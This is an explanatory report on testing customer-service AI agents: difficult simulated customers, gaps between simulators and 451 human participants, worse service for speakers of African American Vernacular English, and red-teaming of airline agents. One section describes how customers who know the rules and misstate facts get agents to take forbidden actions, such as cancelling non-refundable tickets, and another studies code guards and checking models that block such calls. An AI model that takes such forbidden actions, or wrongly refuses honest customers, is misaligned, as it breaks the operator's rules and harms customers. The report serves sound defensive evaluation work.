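τ-bench normally gives the agent a tool for transferring the customer to a person. In an earlier experiment with 240 conversations per condition, GPT-4.1-mini transferred 17 cooperative customers, 58 who asked for unavailable services and 87 who were impatient. Two other models also transferred difficult customers at least twice as often as cooperative ones.

Shim and colleagues decided that so many transfers would make the results hard to interpret, so they removed the transfer tool and the eight τ-bench tasks in which a transfer is the correct outcome. This makes sense for a study of how well agents handle difficult people, but it means the main results describe an agent that cannot transfer a customer to a human. A shop's agent usually can, so in practice some of the experiment's failures would become transfers, which take up staff time but don't leave the customer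 with the wrong booking.

### Newer models

All five models in the study were small or old by late 2026. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a benchmark called RUT-Bench. The benchmark is built from 234 tasks in simulated systems for healthcare, finance, travel and other fields. For each task, a language model wrote an ideal customer's messages and then rewrote them in six difficult ways, giving 1,638 samples. Since every task exists in all seven versions, differences in score between versions should come from the customer's behaviour.

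The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 37.3 per cent overall. Difficult customers explain only a small part of the low scores, because even with ideal customers the best score was 44.9 per cent. The grading is strict, because the agent must make every required tool call in a permitted order and leave the records correct. Yang and colleagues had a model examine the failed runs of four agents, and the most common fault it found was making tool calls in the wrong order. Agents often changed a record without first looking up the information they needed.

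The next table gives the average success rates of the five proprietary models, and the relative drops for those five and for seven small or inexpensive models.

| Customer's behaviour | Success rate, proprietary models | Drop from ideal, proprietary models | Drop from ideal, lightweight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 42.9% | – | – |
| Leaves out essential details | 23.5% | 45.2% | 55.8% |
| Mentions details or options that don't exist | 31.8% | 25.9% | 31.2% |
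| Sets contradictory conditions | 33.7% | 21.5% | 29.4% |
| Gives too much information | 35.9% | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Is impatient or hostile | 38.1% | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| Switches goals | 39.3% | 8.4% | 23.0% |

Vagueness is by far the most damaging behaviour in RUT-Bench, while Shim and colleagues found digression worse than incomplete messages. Differences in design probably explain much of why the results differ. Shim's customers eventually supply whatever they left out, whereas RUT-Bench's messages are written in advance, so a customer who omits a date may have no answer when the agent asks for it. Yang and colleagues checked that the agent could infer the missing details from context, and they criticise models for asking. A shop might prefer the agent to ask, since asking which of two orders to cancel annoys a customer less than cancelling the wrong one. Some of the 45 per cent drop therefore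 reflects caution that would be welcome in practice.

Agents can do poorly even when the customer can answer their questions. *AppWorld-UL* has 306 tasks in which the agent must ask a simulated user for clarification, get confirmation or explain that a request is impossible, and the user responds. GPT-5 completed 38.2 per cent of the tasks.

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, October 2026) tests more recent models on 580 tasks in ten fields. Each simulated customer expresses one of 22 emotions, from annoyance to relief, and can leave if the agent wastes their time. When a related model, GLM-5.2, played the customer, the open model GLM-5.3 completed an average of 78.6 per cent of the tasks and succeeded in all three attempts on 66.5 per cent. When an older Qwen model played the customer, those figures fell to 51.9 and 31.7 per cent. Changing the simulator thus lowered this agent's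 scores more than most of the difficult behaviours lowered agents' scores in the other two studies. The main results include no unemotional customers for comparison, so they don't show how much the emotions themselves hurt performance.

Singh and colleagues also found that, in every group of models, agents that responded with empathy asked more follow-up questions. Empathy was associated with slightly higher success in several settings, particularly with sad customers, but with lower success for most model groups when customers were afraid. These are correlations, but they suggest that sympathy is best kept short and followed by a useful tool call.

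### How common difficult customers are

To choose realistic behaviours, Yang and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with language models, and had GPT-5.4 sort them. The model put 22.6 per cent of them into one of the six difficult categories. Leaving out details was the most common behaviour, followed by giving too much information and mentioning things that don't exist, while hostility was rare.

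RUT-Bench contains a much higher share of difficult customers, six in every seven. If 22.6 per cent of customers were difficult and all of those were vague, the most damaging kind, the proprietary models' average would fall from 42.9 to about 38.5 per cent. Difficult behaviour may therefore lower a typical business's average by a few percentage points, although the vague customers' chances of success would nearly halve.

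The estimate depends on how GPT-5.4 distinguished short requests from vague ones. Vagueness looks far more common in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. A model rated how precisely people worded their requests, and the most common score was 2, near the vague end of the scale. Some friction occurred in 49.7 per cent of the conversations, but users and Claude both contributed to it, and it often led to a clearer request.

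*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) estimates that at most 4.96 per cent of turns in 777,453 English conversations are hostile, or 0.90 per cent after allowing for false alarms. Even the lower figure includes requests for harmful content and attempts to get around a model's rules, as well as rudeness.

All three samples come from general-purpose chatbots. People contacting an airline about a cancelled flight are probably angrier than people asking for help with an essay, so a company would do better to count the behaviours in its own conversations. It can also generate difficult customers for its own system. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) describes a tool that needs only a description of the chatbot and a connection to it. One model plays the customers and another flags the points where the conversation breaks down. Challenging customers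 exposed breakdowns more effectively than cooperative ones. Somebody still has to read the results, because human annotators did not consider about 28 per cent of the turns the tool flagged in a standard set of English conversations to be breakdowns.

### Training on difficult customers

Companies often train a small model on examples of their own tasks because it is cheaper to run than a large one. Shim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3b this way, using 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations. After training on cooperative customers alone, the model completed 91.6 per cent of tasks with cooperative customers, but only 61.2 per cent when customers asked for unavailable services and 73.0 per cent when their messages were incomplete. Its average across the five kinds of customer was 78.8 per cent.

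The researchers then trained another copy on the same number of conversations, 60 per cent of them with difficult customers. It averaged 86.9 per cent. Success rose most for unavailable services, to 85.7 per cent, and the model did no worse with cooperative customers. Doubling the share of incomplete messages raised the score for that behaviour by another four points but slightly lowered the others, so the average barely changed.

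The same simulator produced both the training conversations and the test, so the model may partly have learned that simulator's patterns. Singh and colleagues offer some evidence that such training carries over to other settings. They trained small models on successful conversations with emotional customers, leaving out those in which the customer walked out. They trained one version on four fields, including airlines and retail, and tested it on six others, such as banking and restaurants. The share of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model completed in all three attempts rose from 5.0 to 8.3 per cent, which is still far too low for use with real customers.

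*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a trial with real people. The researchers trained one copy of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, on standard τ²-bench customers, and another on a mixture of those and simulated customers modelled on recorded human conversations. The second copy did better with sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused customers from the simulator introduced in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Then 36 people held 239 live chats with the two agents, without knowing which was which. The agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4 per cent of tasks, against 29.5 per cent for the other, and took unwanted actions in 10.2 per cent of chats, against 18.6 per cent.

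If the chats were split about evenly, the seven-point difference in success could easily be due to chance. The fall in unwanted actions is somewhat stronger evidence and may matter more to a shop, since mistaken refunds and cancellations can be hard to undo. The better agent also made fewer tool calls (5.0 per chat versus 7.9), but its conversations were slightly longer.

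## Replacing the simulated customers with 451 people

An agent that does well with simulated customers may still do badly with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by putting people in the customer's role for all 165 tasks of the original τ-bench. The term "Sim2Real gap" comes from robotics, where it describes what happens when a machine that works in simulation fails in the real world.

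The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Each participant read a task instruction, such as to return an air purifier, and then chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Afterwards they answered a survey about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again. The researchers collected three conversations for each task. They then had 31 language models play the customer with the same tasks and agent.

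GPT-5 screened the human conversations and rejected those in which the participant had played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. One of the researchers independently judged 51 conversations and agreed with 34 of GPT-5's 36 acceptances, but would have kept 6 of the 15 it rejected. The screening may therefore have removed some of the carelessness that a shop's real customers would show.

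### The User-Sim Index

To summarise the comparison, the researchers created the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four of these concern behaviour. For each one, the researchers counted features of the customers' messages, such as the share that contain a polite word. If the figure is M for a simulator and H for people, the similarity is:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

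Equal figures give a similarity of 100. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent of theirs, so the similarity is 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0 per cent of people's messages and 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity of about 7. A behavioural score averages several such similarities.

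The fifth score, calibration, measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the model's survey answers match the answers people gave about the same conversations.

The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model. The last column of the table shows how closely groups of participants matched one another.

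| Score | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubts and challenges | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Calibration | The agent's success rates | 87.8 | 93.1 |
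| Ratings | Survey answers | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average of the six | 76.0 | 92.9 |

A second table in the same paper lists people at 92.7 and gives quite different calibration errors for some models (for GPT-5.1, 0.33 in one table and 0.17 in the other). DeepSeek-V3.1 ranks first in both tables.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 scored about 60, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored about 69. Four models trained specifically to imitate people scored between 47 and 67.

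The User-Sim Index mostly compares averages of things like tone and length, so a simulator could ask for the wrong item in a perfectly human tone and lose few points. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a different team (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately damaged simulators in ten ways, for example by telling them to pursue another goal or to approve broken work. The behavioural part of the index did not reliably fall in any of the ten cases. The team's own measures caught all ten, though the team had designed both the damage and the measures. They also worked with people who were making things like web apps and logos, so the index might do better on customer service.

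### Full sentences and good manners

The participant returning the air purifier gave a name and postcode in three words when the agent asked for them, and answered "I am not sure" when it asked which order. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave those details in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight messages and GPT-4o needed three.

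Simulators also give more of their information early. In a sample of 50 tasks, people put 32 per cent of their words in their first two messages, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-5-mini. An agent that receives everything at the start gets little practice at working out what is missing.

In another task, the agent found the wrong flight booking. The participant replied "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one, even though it had just said that booking was for a different trip. Overall, GPT-4o switched to an alternative request in 19.1 per cent of its messages, compared with 8.4 per cent for people, who were more likely to complain. These figures come from searching for words such as "instead" or "useless" anywhere in a conversation, so they don't show how customers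 responded to particular mistakes.

Newer models may be less agreeable when they simulate users. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used 1,777 real chats in which an AI assistant had just challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5 per cent of the challenges and 8.2 per cent of the endorsements. A simulator based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time in both cases. It objected mainly when it judged the assistant to be wrong, and sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. Three of the four other GPT and Claude simulators also pushed back more than real users did. These were general conversations rather than complaints to a shop, but the results suggest that developers can't assume a simulator is too agreeable, or make it realistic simply by asking for more resistance.

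Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried something similar on the 50 sample tasks. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for people, and emotional messages became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

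### Success rates and satisfaction

The agent completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent. A company that relied on the simulator with the highest completion rate would expect 222 failures per thousand customers, but would get 364 if its customers were like the participants.

The agent did worse with the four models trained to imitate people than with real people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions. A simulator could therefore produce the same success rate as real people by accident, if it were too helpful in some conversations and too confused in others.

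Simulators also overrated how human the agent felt. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations 1.11 points higher than the participants did. It was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

The participants often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check as well. They considered the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that passed. Some of the disagreement arises because many of the original airline tasks have wrong answer keys. Participants may also have missed errors, such as a wrong item number, when the agent ended with a confident message. Other disagreements come from correct refusals, which can pass the check but leave customers without what they wanted. The agent passed the check in 81 per cent of the conversations where participants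 said that a policy had stood in the way.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the automatic score is unrelated to quality as people perceive it. That is a good reason to add human ratings to the automatic check, but not to replace it, because a customer can be happy with a refund that the policy forbids.

### Eighteen tasks in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used fewer tasks and a more varied group of people. It first showed that an agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at the role, or it may have seen the public tasks in training.

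To compare the simulated customers with people, the researchers first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these tasks with the GPT-4o agent.

The researchers measured the mismatch with a calibration error. At each level of difficulty they took the difference between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator, ignored its sign, and averaged the differences, weighting each level by its share of the human conversations:

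calibration error = the sum over levels of (share of conversations) × |success with people − success with simulator|

Suppose an agent completes 80 per cent of the easy tasks and 20 per cent of the hard ones with simulated customers, but 60 per cent of the easy tasks and 40 per cent of the hard ones with people. If half the conversations are easy and half hard, the average is 50 per cent in both cases. The calibration error is still 20 points, because the simulated rate is off by 20 points at each difficulty level and the errors cancel out only in the average.

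In the study, the simulated success rate averaged 50.0 per cent over the six levels. Participants who spoke Standard American English had almost the same average, 50.6 per cent, yet the calibration error for them was 11.7 points. For all the American participants, the success rate was 45.2 per cent and the error was 15.1 points.

### Who the agent served worse

The agent succeeded in 39.4 per cent of tasks when the participant spoke African American Vernacular English, a dialect used by many Black Americans. This was 11 points lower than for speakers of Standard American English, and the gap remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulator also reflected this group's experience less accurately, with a calibration error of 20.3 points.

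The gap was wider among older participants. The success rates were 49.2 and 41.0 per cent for those under 35, and 52.1 and 33.4 per cent for those aged 55 and over, though only 22 people in the older group spoke African American Vernacular English.

It isn't clear what caused the gap. Everyone in one group was white and everyone in the other was Black, and the researchers sorted them by the dialect they said they used every day, not by what they typed. The two groups' messages were similar in length and politeness. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent chose the right action but entered a wrong detail in 39.0 per cent of conversations, compared with 25.2 per cent for the other group. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer agents might have a smaller gap or none, but a company that tests only with a standard simulator wouldn't find out.

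Differences between countries were smaller, and none was statistically significant. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success ranged from 43.5 per cent in Kenya to 46.2 per cent in India.

Adjusting the simulator reduced the calibration error for some groups but raised it for others. When the researchers told it to use polite words sparingly, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical local name and a home city cut the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants and raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans.

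### Do simulators flatter agents?

The two studies seem to disagree. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators inflate success, while Seshadri and colleagues report errors in both directions. The agent succeeded with Americans only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs, and 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation.

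Much of the disagreement comes from comparing an average from one study with a breakdown from the other. On average, the second study also found inflation, of about five points for Americans overall and more than ten for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The first study used a different agent and many simulators, some of which inflated results more than others.

The understatement on the hardest tasks is also partly a product of the method. The researchers used the same five simulated runs to choose the tasks and to estimate the simulator's success rate, and an agent can fail all five by chance on a task it would sometimes complete. If every true success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely beforehand, the expected rate is 1/7 (14 per cent) after no successes in five runs and 4/7 (57 per cent) after three. On this rough assumption, chance would account for nearly half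 of the 31-point understatement on the hardest tasks, but only about 3 of the 21 points of overstatement on the moderate ones. The evidence that simulators can overstate agents' performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they understate it, although with three tasks at each level neither figure is precise.

### What paid participants leave out

The people in both studies were playing a role. They had no money at stake in the refund or the flight, and nobody asked them to cheat, so neither study can show how an agent handles customers who lie.

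Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2 per cent of the failures with people and 40.0 per cent of those with simulators. Real customers might do better than the participants did, because someone who wants her own money back is unlikely to forget why she got in touch, while a person playing a role can easily overlook the second half of a written instruction.

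But participants with an assigned goal have less reason to lose interest. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, where an AI sales agent dealt with parents seeking partners for their adult children. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the beginning of a real conversation and had it write the parent's next message. Among parents who never paid, 25.1 per cent of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. Where one parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked about the price. The simulated messages were much closer to the real ones for parents who eventually paid.

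Telling the model it could be uninterested corrected most of the error for non-buyers but made the simulated buyers too reluctant. The evidence is limited because another language model classified the messages and matchmaking is an unusual business, but the problem probably extends to customer service. A shop would want to count it as a failure when a customer gives up halfway through a complaint, but both a simulator and a paid participant are likely to carry on to the end.

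### Where simulators remain useful

Neither team wants to abandon simulators. Zhou, Sun and colleagues value them for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models. A developer can rerun hundreds of conversations after every change to an agent, which would be slow and expensive with people. Simulators also allow tests that are impossible with people. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) saved conversations partway through and restarted them with a different customer reply. This exposed more failures for the same amount of computing than starting afresh each time.

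Simulated tests are good at finding faults. If an agent refunds the wrong order after a plausible message from a simulated customer, the developer has a fault to fix, even if real customers rarely send such messages. The success rate is harder to interpret because it measures how the agent does with that particular simulator. A shop cannot learn from it what share of its real customers will get the right result or whether they will be satisfied. If the simulated customers all behave the same way, the test also will not show that some groups get worse service.

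Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents by the reactions of simulated users and compared this with a ranking based on real users. The best of six simulators matched the real users' order for about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents. That is accurate enough to rule out a weak agent but not to choose between two similar ones.

Seshadri and colleagues recommend testing with several simulators and, where possible, checking the results against a diverse group of people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest having people repeat only a smaller set of tasks, covering each type of request and both easy and hard cases, to see whether the ranking of agents holds. The number of conversations needed depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. It needs about 160 conversations with people and as many simulated ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap like the one between 63.6 and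 77.8 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For a gap of five percentage points it needs about 1,400 of each, and more if it wants separate results for different groups of customers.

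## Enforcing an airline's rules when customers lie

The people and models that played customers in the earlier tests had no reason to cheat, but airlines also deal with customers who try to get refunds they know the rules deny them. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM, 2025) turned τ-bench into a test of how well agents resist customers who know the company's rules and misstate facts to get something the rules forbid.

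### Counting forbidden actions

τ-bench normally measures whether the agent completes its task. An agent can fail at that without giving a dishonest customer anything, for example by calling the wrong tool and cancelling nothing. The IBM team therefore counted only the runs in which the agent took a specific forbidden action, such as cancelling a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable.

To identify these actions for the airline, the researchers ran a second agent on all 50 tasks and told it to do whatever the customer asked, regardless of policy. They listed every action it took that was missing from the answer key, then checked by hand which ones broke a rule, excluding harmless differences such as an extra look-up. They ended up with 20 tasks.

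Most requests in the retail tasks are legitimate, so the team added a rule that the agent had to check a secret code with a new tool before opening or changing a customer's order. The tool always returned a failure, so an agent that went ahead had broken the rule. This produced another 30 tasks.

A simulated customer attempted each task four times. When the customer asked for something the policy forbade without lying, as in the original τ-bench, GPT-4o complied in 42.5 per cent of the 80 airline conversations. When the customer knew the rules and misstated facts, the figure rose to 70.0 per cent. The rates for the four other models tested against the dishonest customer ranged from 53.8 to 80.0 per cent. Lying clearly helped the customer, but part of the problem was that GPT-4o often broke the policy even without deception.

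Agents followed the retail identity check far more reliably. GPT-4o never broke it for a customer who simply asked, and broke it in only 3 of 120 conversations with a dishonest one. Weaker models did worse, with a failure rate of up to 31.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-70B, and Nakash and colleagues stress that agents can fail even on a rule this simple. Someone writing a policy can probably learn more from the contrast with the airline. In retail, the agent got a tool result showing that the check had failed, and the rule required it to stop. The airline's rules depend on several facts about the ticket, and an agent can take the customer's word for them instead of looking them up. This difference could plausibly explain the gap, but the two sets of tasks differ in other ways too.

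### Reminding the model of the rules

The researchers tried three defences, all of which add text to what the model reads. The first marked off the policy and told the model to give it top priority, followed by its other instructions and then the customer. The second repeated the whole policy before each of the agent's replies. The third repeated only the rules relevant to the customer's request, which another language model had picked out. The table shows how often GPT-4o took the forbidden airline action with dishonest customers.

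| Defence | Single attempt | At least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Policy ranked above the customer | 57.5% | 80.0% |
| Whole policy repeated | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Relevant rules repeated | 36.2% | 55.0% |

Nakash and colleagues suspect that agents in long conversations follow the customer's latest messages and neglect the policy. A reminder puts the rules next to those messages, and a short one contains less irrelevant text to distract the model. The results fit this explanation, though the researchers did not test it separately.

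Ranking the policy above the customer's messages establishes which the model should follow when they conflict, but a customer's false statement may not visibly conflict with the policy. If the model wrongly treats a ticket as insured, it can cancel the ticket and still appear to follow the policy. The reminders have the same weakness because they restate the rule without checking the fact. This is probably one reason all three defences kept failing when the customer tried again.

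The best defence may also be less effective in real use than in this test. The researchers selected the relevant rules in advance from the test's description of what the customer wanted, whereas a live system would have to select them from what the customer chose to say. The reminder was also much less effective for some other models. It lowered Qwen2.5-70B's rate only from 80.0 to 71.2 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 53.8 to 56.2 per cent. Averaged across the five models, dishonest customers still succeeded at least once in four attempts on 76 per cent of the tasks.

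### How small failure rates grow

As with pass@k, if n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

GPT-4o's retail failure rate of 2.5 per cent implies that the chance of at least one failure is about 10 per cent over four attempts, just over half over 28 and 92 per cent over 100. To keep that chance below 5 per cent over 100 attempts, the failure rate per attempt must be no more than about 0.05 per cent. A test with 80 conversations cannot establish a rate that low. Even if the agent resisted in all 80, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3.7 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate of 0.05 per cent with the same confidence would take nearly 6,000 conversations without a failure.

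The formula overestimates the risk when some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. At a success rate of 36.2 per cent per attempt, it predicts that customers will succeed at least once in four attempts on about 83 per cent of tasks, but the IBM team measured 55 per cent. With the best reminder, customers never succeeded on nine of the 20 tasks but succeeded repeatedly on others. A company can therefore identify the requests that succeed and put firmer checks on them.

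In other situations the formula underestimates the risk. The simulated customers did not learn from one attempt to the next, but real ones can change their story or share what worked. A company can limit attempts by counting refusals per booking instead of per chat, and passing the case to staff after a few. It should still expect many attempts in total, since n counts attempts by all its dishonest customers.

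### Newer models and tougher customers

Models newer than GPT-4o refuse more reliably. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), from the Korean university KAIST, tested three models on the 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench where the correct response is to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 23 of them right in all four trials, while GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 18. GPT 5.4 failed at least once on 25 per cent of the tasks, whereas GPT-4o had taken a forbidden action at least once on 60 per cent of IBM's tasks when customers simply asked. The two sets of tasks are not identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest progress.

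*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on newly generated versions of the τ²-bench settings, in which customers are vaguer and less cooperative. Some demand what the policy forbids or give wrong information. The researchers also added misleading records to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants. With Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer, success on the airline tasks changed as follows.

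| Agent | Corrected τ²-bench tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 34% |

The size of the drop depends on which model simulates the customer. When GPT-5.2 played the customer, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell less, from 82 to 56 per cent, while GPT-5.2's score as the agent fell from 58 to 34 per cent.

Keren and colleagues measured completed tasks rather than successful attacks. An agent scores zero if it wrongly refuses an honest customer or grants a forbidden refund. The new tasks also require more varied combinations of tool calls, so lying customers explain only part of the drop. Neither this study nor the KAIST one used IBM's dishonest customers, so neither provides a 2026 figure comparable to GPT-4o's 70 per cent.

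### Turning the policy into code

Code placed between the model and its tools can block a forbidden call that the model generates despite its instructions. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), a second IBM team, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, automated much of the work of writing such code.

Before launch, a language model reads the policy and matches each rule to the tools it restricts. It also writes example requests that obey each rule and others that break it. The system turns these examples into tests, and a model writes a small checking program, or guard, for each tool. The model revises the guard until it passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts. A human expert can correct the list of rules during this process. Once the agent is in use, each guard runs just before its tool. If the guard finds a violation, the tool does not run and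 the agent receives an explanation so that it can correct its plan.

Zwerdling and colleagues tested the guards on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. The guards raised the success rate from 45.0 to 68.5 per cent, and the probability of succeeding ten times out of ten from 22.7 to 50.0 per cent. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised that probability only to 27.3 per cent. Guards produced by the best fully automatic process passed an average of only 75 per cent of the researchers' hand-written tests.

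Several teams developed the idea further in 2026. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) wrote the rules in Datalog, a language for logical queries, and tested them with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average success on the airline tasks rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent, and the share of tasks completed in all four trials rose from 58.0 to 67.3 per cent. GPT-5.2 gained most on the second measure, from 34 to 62 per cent, while Gemini fell from 76 to 68 per cent.

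Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues' *LEANGUARD* (2026) writes the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proves that its program allows a tool call only when those rules permit it. Across the airline, retail and telecom tasks, five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden changes to records without the program and none with it. Their success rate fell slightly, from 72.7 to 70.9 per cent. The proof does not show that the rules in Lean match the airline's policy, so people still have to check the translation.

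*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), from the company Corners, measured the share of an agent's changes to records that broke a rule. On the airline tasks, the guard reduced this share from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent. Most of the violations without the guard involved acting without the customer's confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the share without the guard is 36.8 per cent. With the guard, the agent made a third as many changes but completed somewhat more tasks, so the guard did not reduce violations merely by stopping the agent from working.

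### A cancellation, step by step

The τ-bench airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, or at any time if the airline itself cancelled the flight. After that, economy and basic economy tickets need travel insurance, which covers only certain reasons, such as illness. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation. A guard for the cancellation tool could work like this:

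```
check_cancellation(reservation_number, logged_in_customer):

    booking = look up reservation_number in the airline's database

    if booking is missing or belongs to another customer:
        REFUSE
    if any flight on the booking has departed:
        HAND OVER to staff

    if the airline cancelled the flight
       or the booking is no more than 24 hours old
       or the fare is business class:
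        evidence_needed = no
    else if the booking includes insurance:
        evidence_needed = yes
    else:
        REFUSE

    if evidence_needed and staff have not accepted any evidence:
        HAND OVER to staff
    if the customer has not confirmed this cancellation:
        ASK for confirmation

    ALLOW
```

Suppose a customer bought an uninsured basic economy ticket three days ago but tells the agent that he bought it this morning with insurance. The agent may accept this and generate the tool call. The guard takes only the reservation number from that call and gets the customer's identity from his login. It then checks the database, finds the real booking time and no insurance, and blocks the call. Repeating the lie doesn't help, because its probability of success is zero on every attempt. This holds only if the database is correct and every other tool that could produce the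 same result has its own check.

The guard must also behave safely when information is missing. The rule "block if the ticket is uninsured" may let a cancellation through when the insurance field is empty, whereas "allow only if the ticket is insured" blocks it. For this reason, Yu and colleagues prefer the second form for rules about authorisation and confirmation.

Confirmation is one of the few things for which the customer's word is enough, because the decision to cancel is his. But the agent's claim that he agreed should not count as confirmation. In Sankar and colleagues' design, a confirmation applies to one exact action and works only once, so a customer's agreement to cancel one booking cannot be used to cancel another.

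### Claims that no database can settle

Now suppose the ticket is insured and the customer says he is too ill to fly. The airline's database contains his fare and booking time but not his health, so code can require him to give a reason but cannot verify it.

The airline rules in Palumbo and colleagues' system take the cancellation reason from what the customer says in the chat, so a false reason passes the check just as a true one does. Kang and colleagues also point out that these rules recognise statements by searching for keywords, which could lead the system to refuse a customer who describes a genuine illness in unexpected words.

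The airline needs either a document, such as a doctor's letter, or a person who can judge the customer's claim. Documents can be forged, as Anthropic's Project Vend showed, so a letter that only the agent has read adds limited protection. An airline might sensibly refund a £60 ticket without evidence, because arguing could cost more than the refund, but insist on evidence for a £2,000 ticket.

Guards on tools also miss harm that the agent does only through what it says. In customer-service and travel tests, attacks meant to produce a harmful reply still succeeded in 30.2 per cent of runs with Sankar and colleagues' program, compared with 41.0 per cent without it. Such a guard would not have helped Air Canada, because its chatbot misled Jake Moffatt without calling a tool.

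### Choosing between instructions, checking models and code

Kang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the airline's requirements concern the conversation, such as whether the agent offered insurance and received an answer. Their system, PolicyGuard, uses a second language model to check these requirements. Whenever the agent proposes to change a record, the second model reads the whole conversation, works through a checklist for the tool that would make the change, and either allows the change or reports to the agent what is missing. With this check, all three of their agents correctly refused all 24 forbidden requests in all four trials. A later system, *PolicyGuide* (2026), tracks unfinished steps throughout the conversation instead of waiting for the agent to propose a change.

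| | Instructions | Checking model | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any rule that someone can write down, including rules about what the agent says | Rules about the conversation as well as the records | Mainly rules about recorded facts |
| Running cost | A longer prompt | An extra model call for each proposed change | Almost none |
| Wrongful refusals | Vary from run to run | Vary with the model and the checklist | The same honest request fails every time if the rule is wrong |
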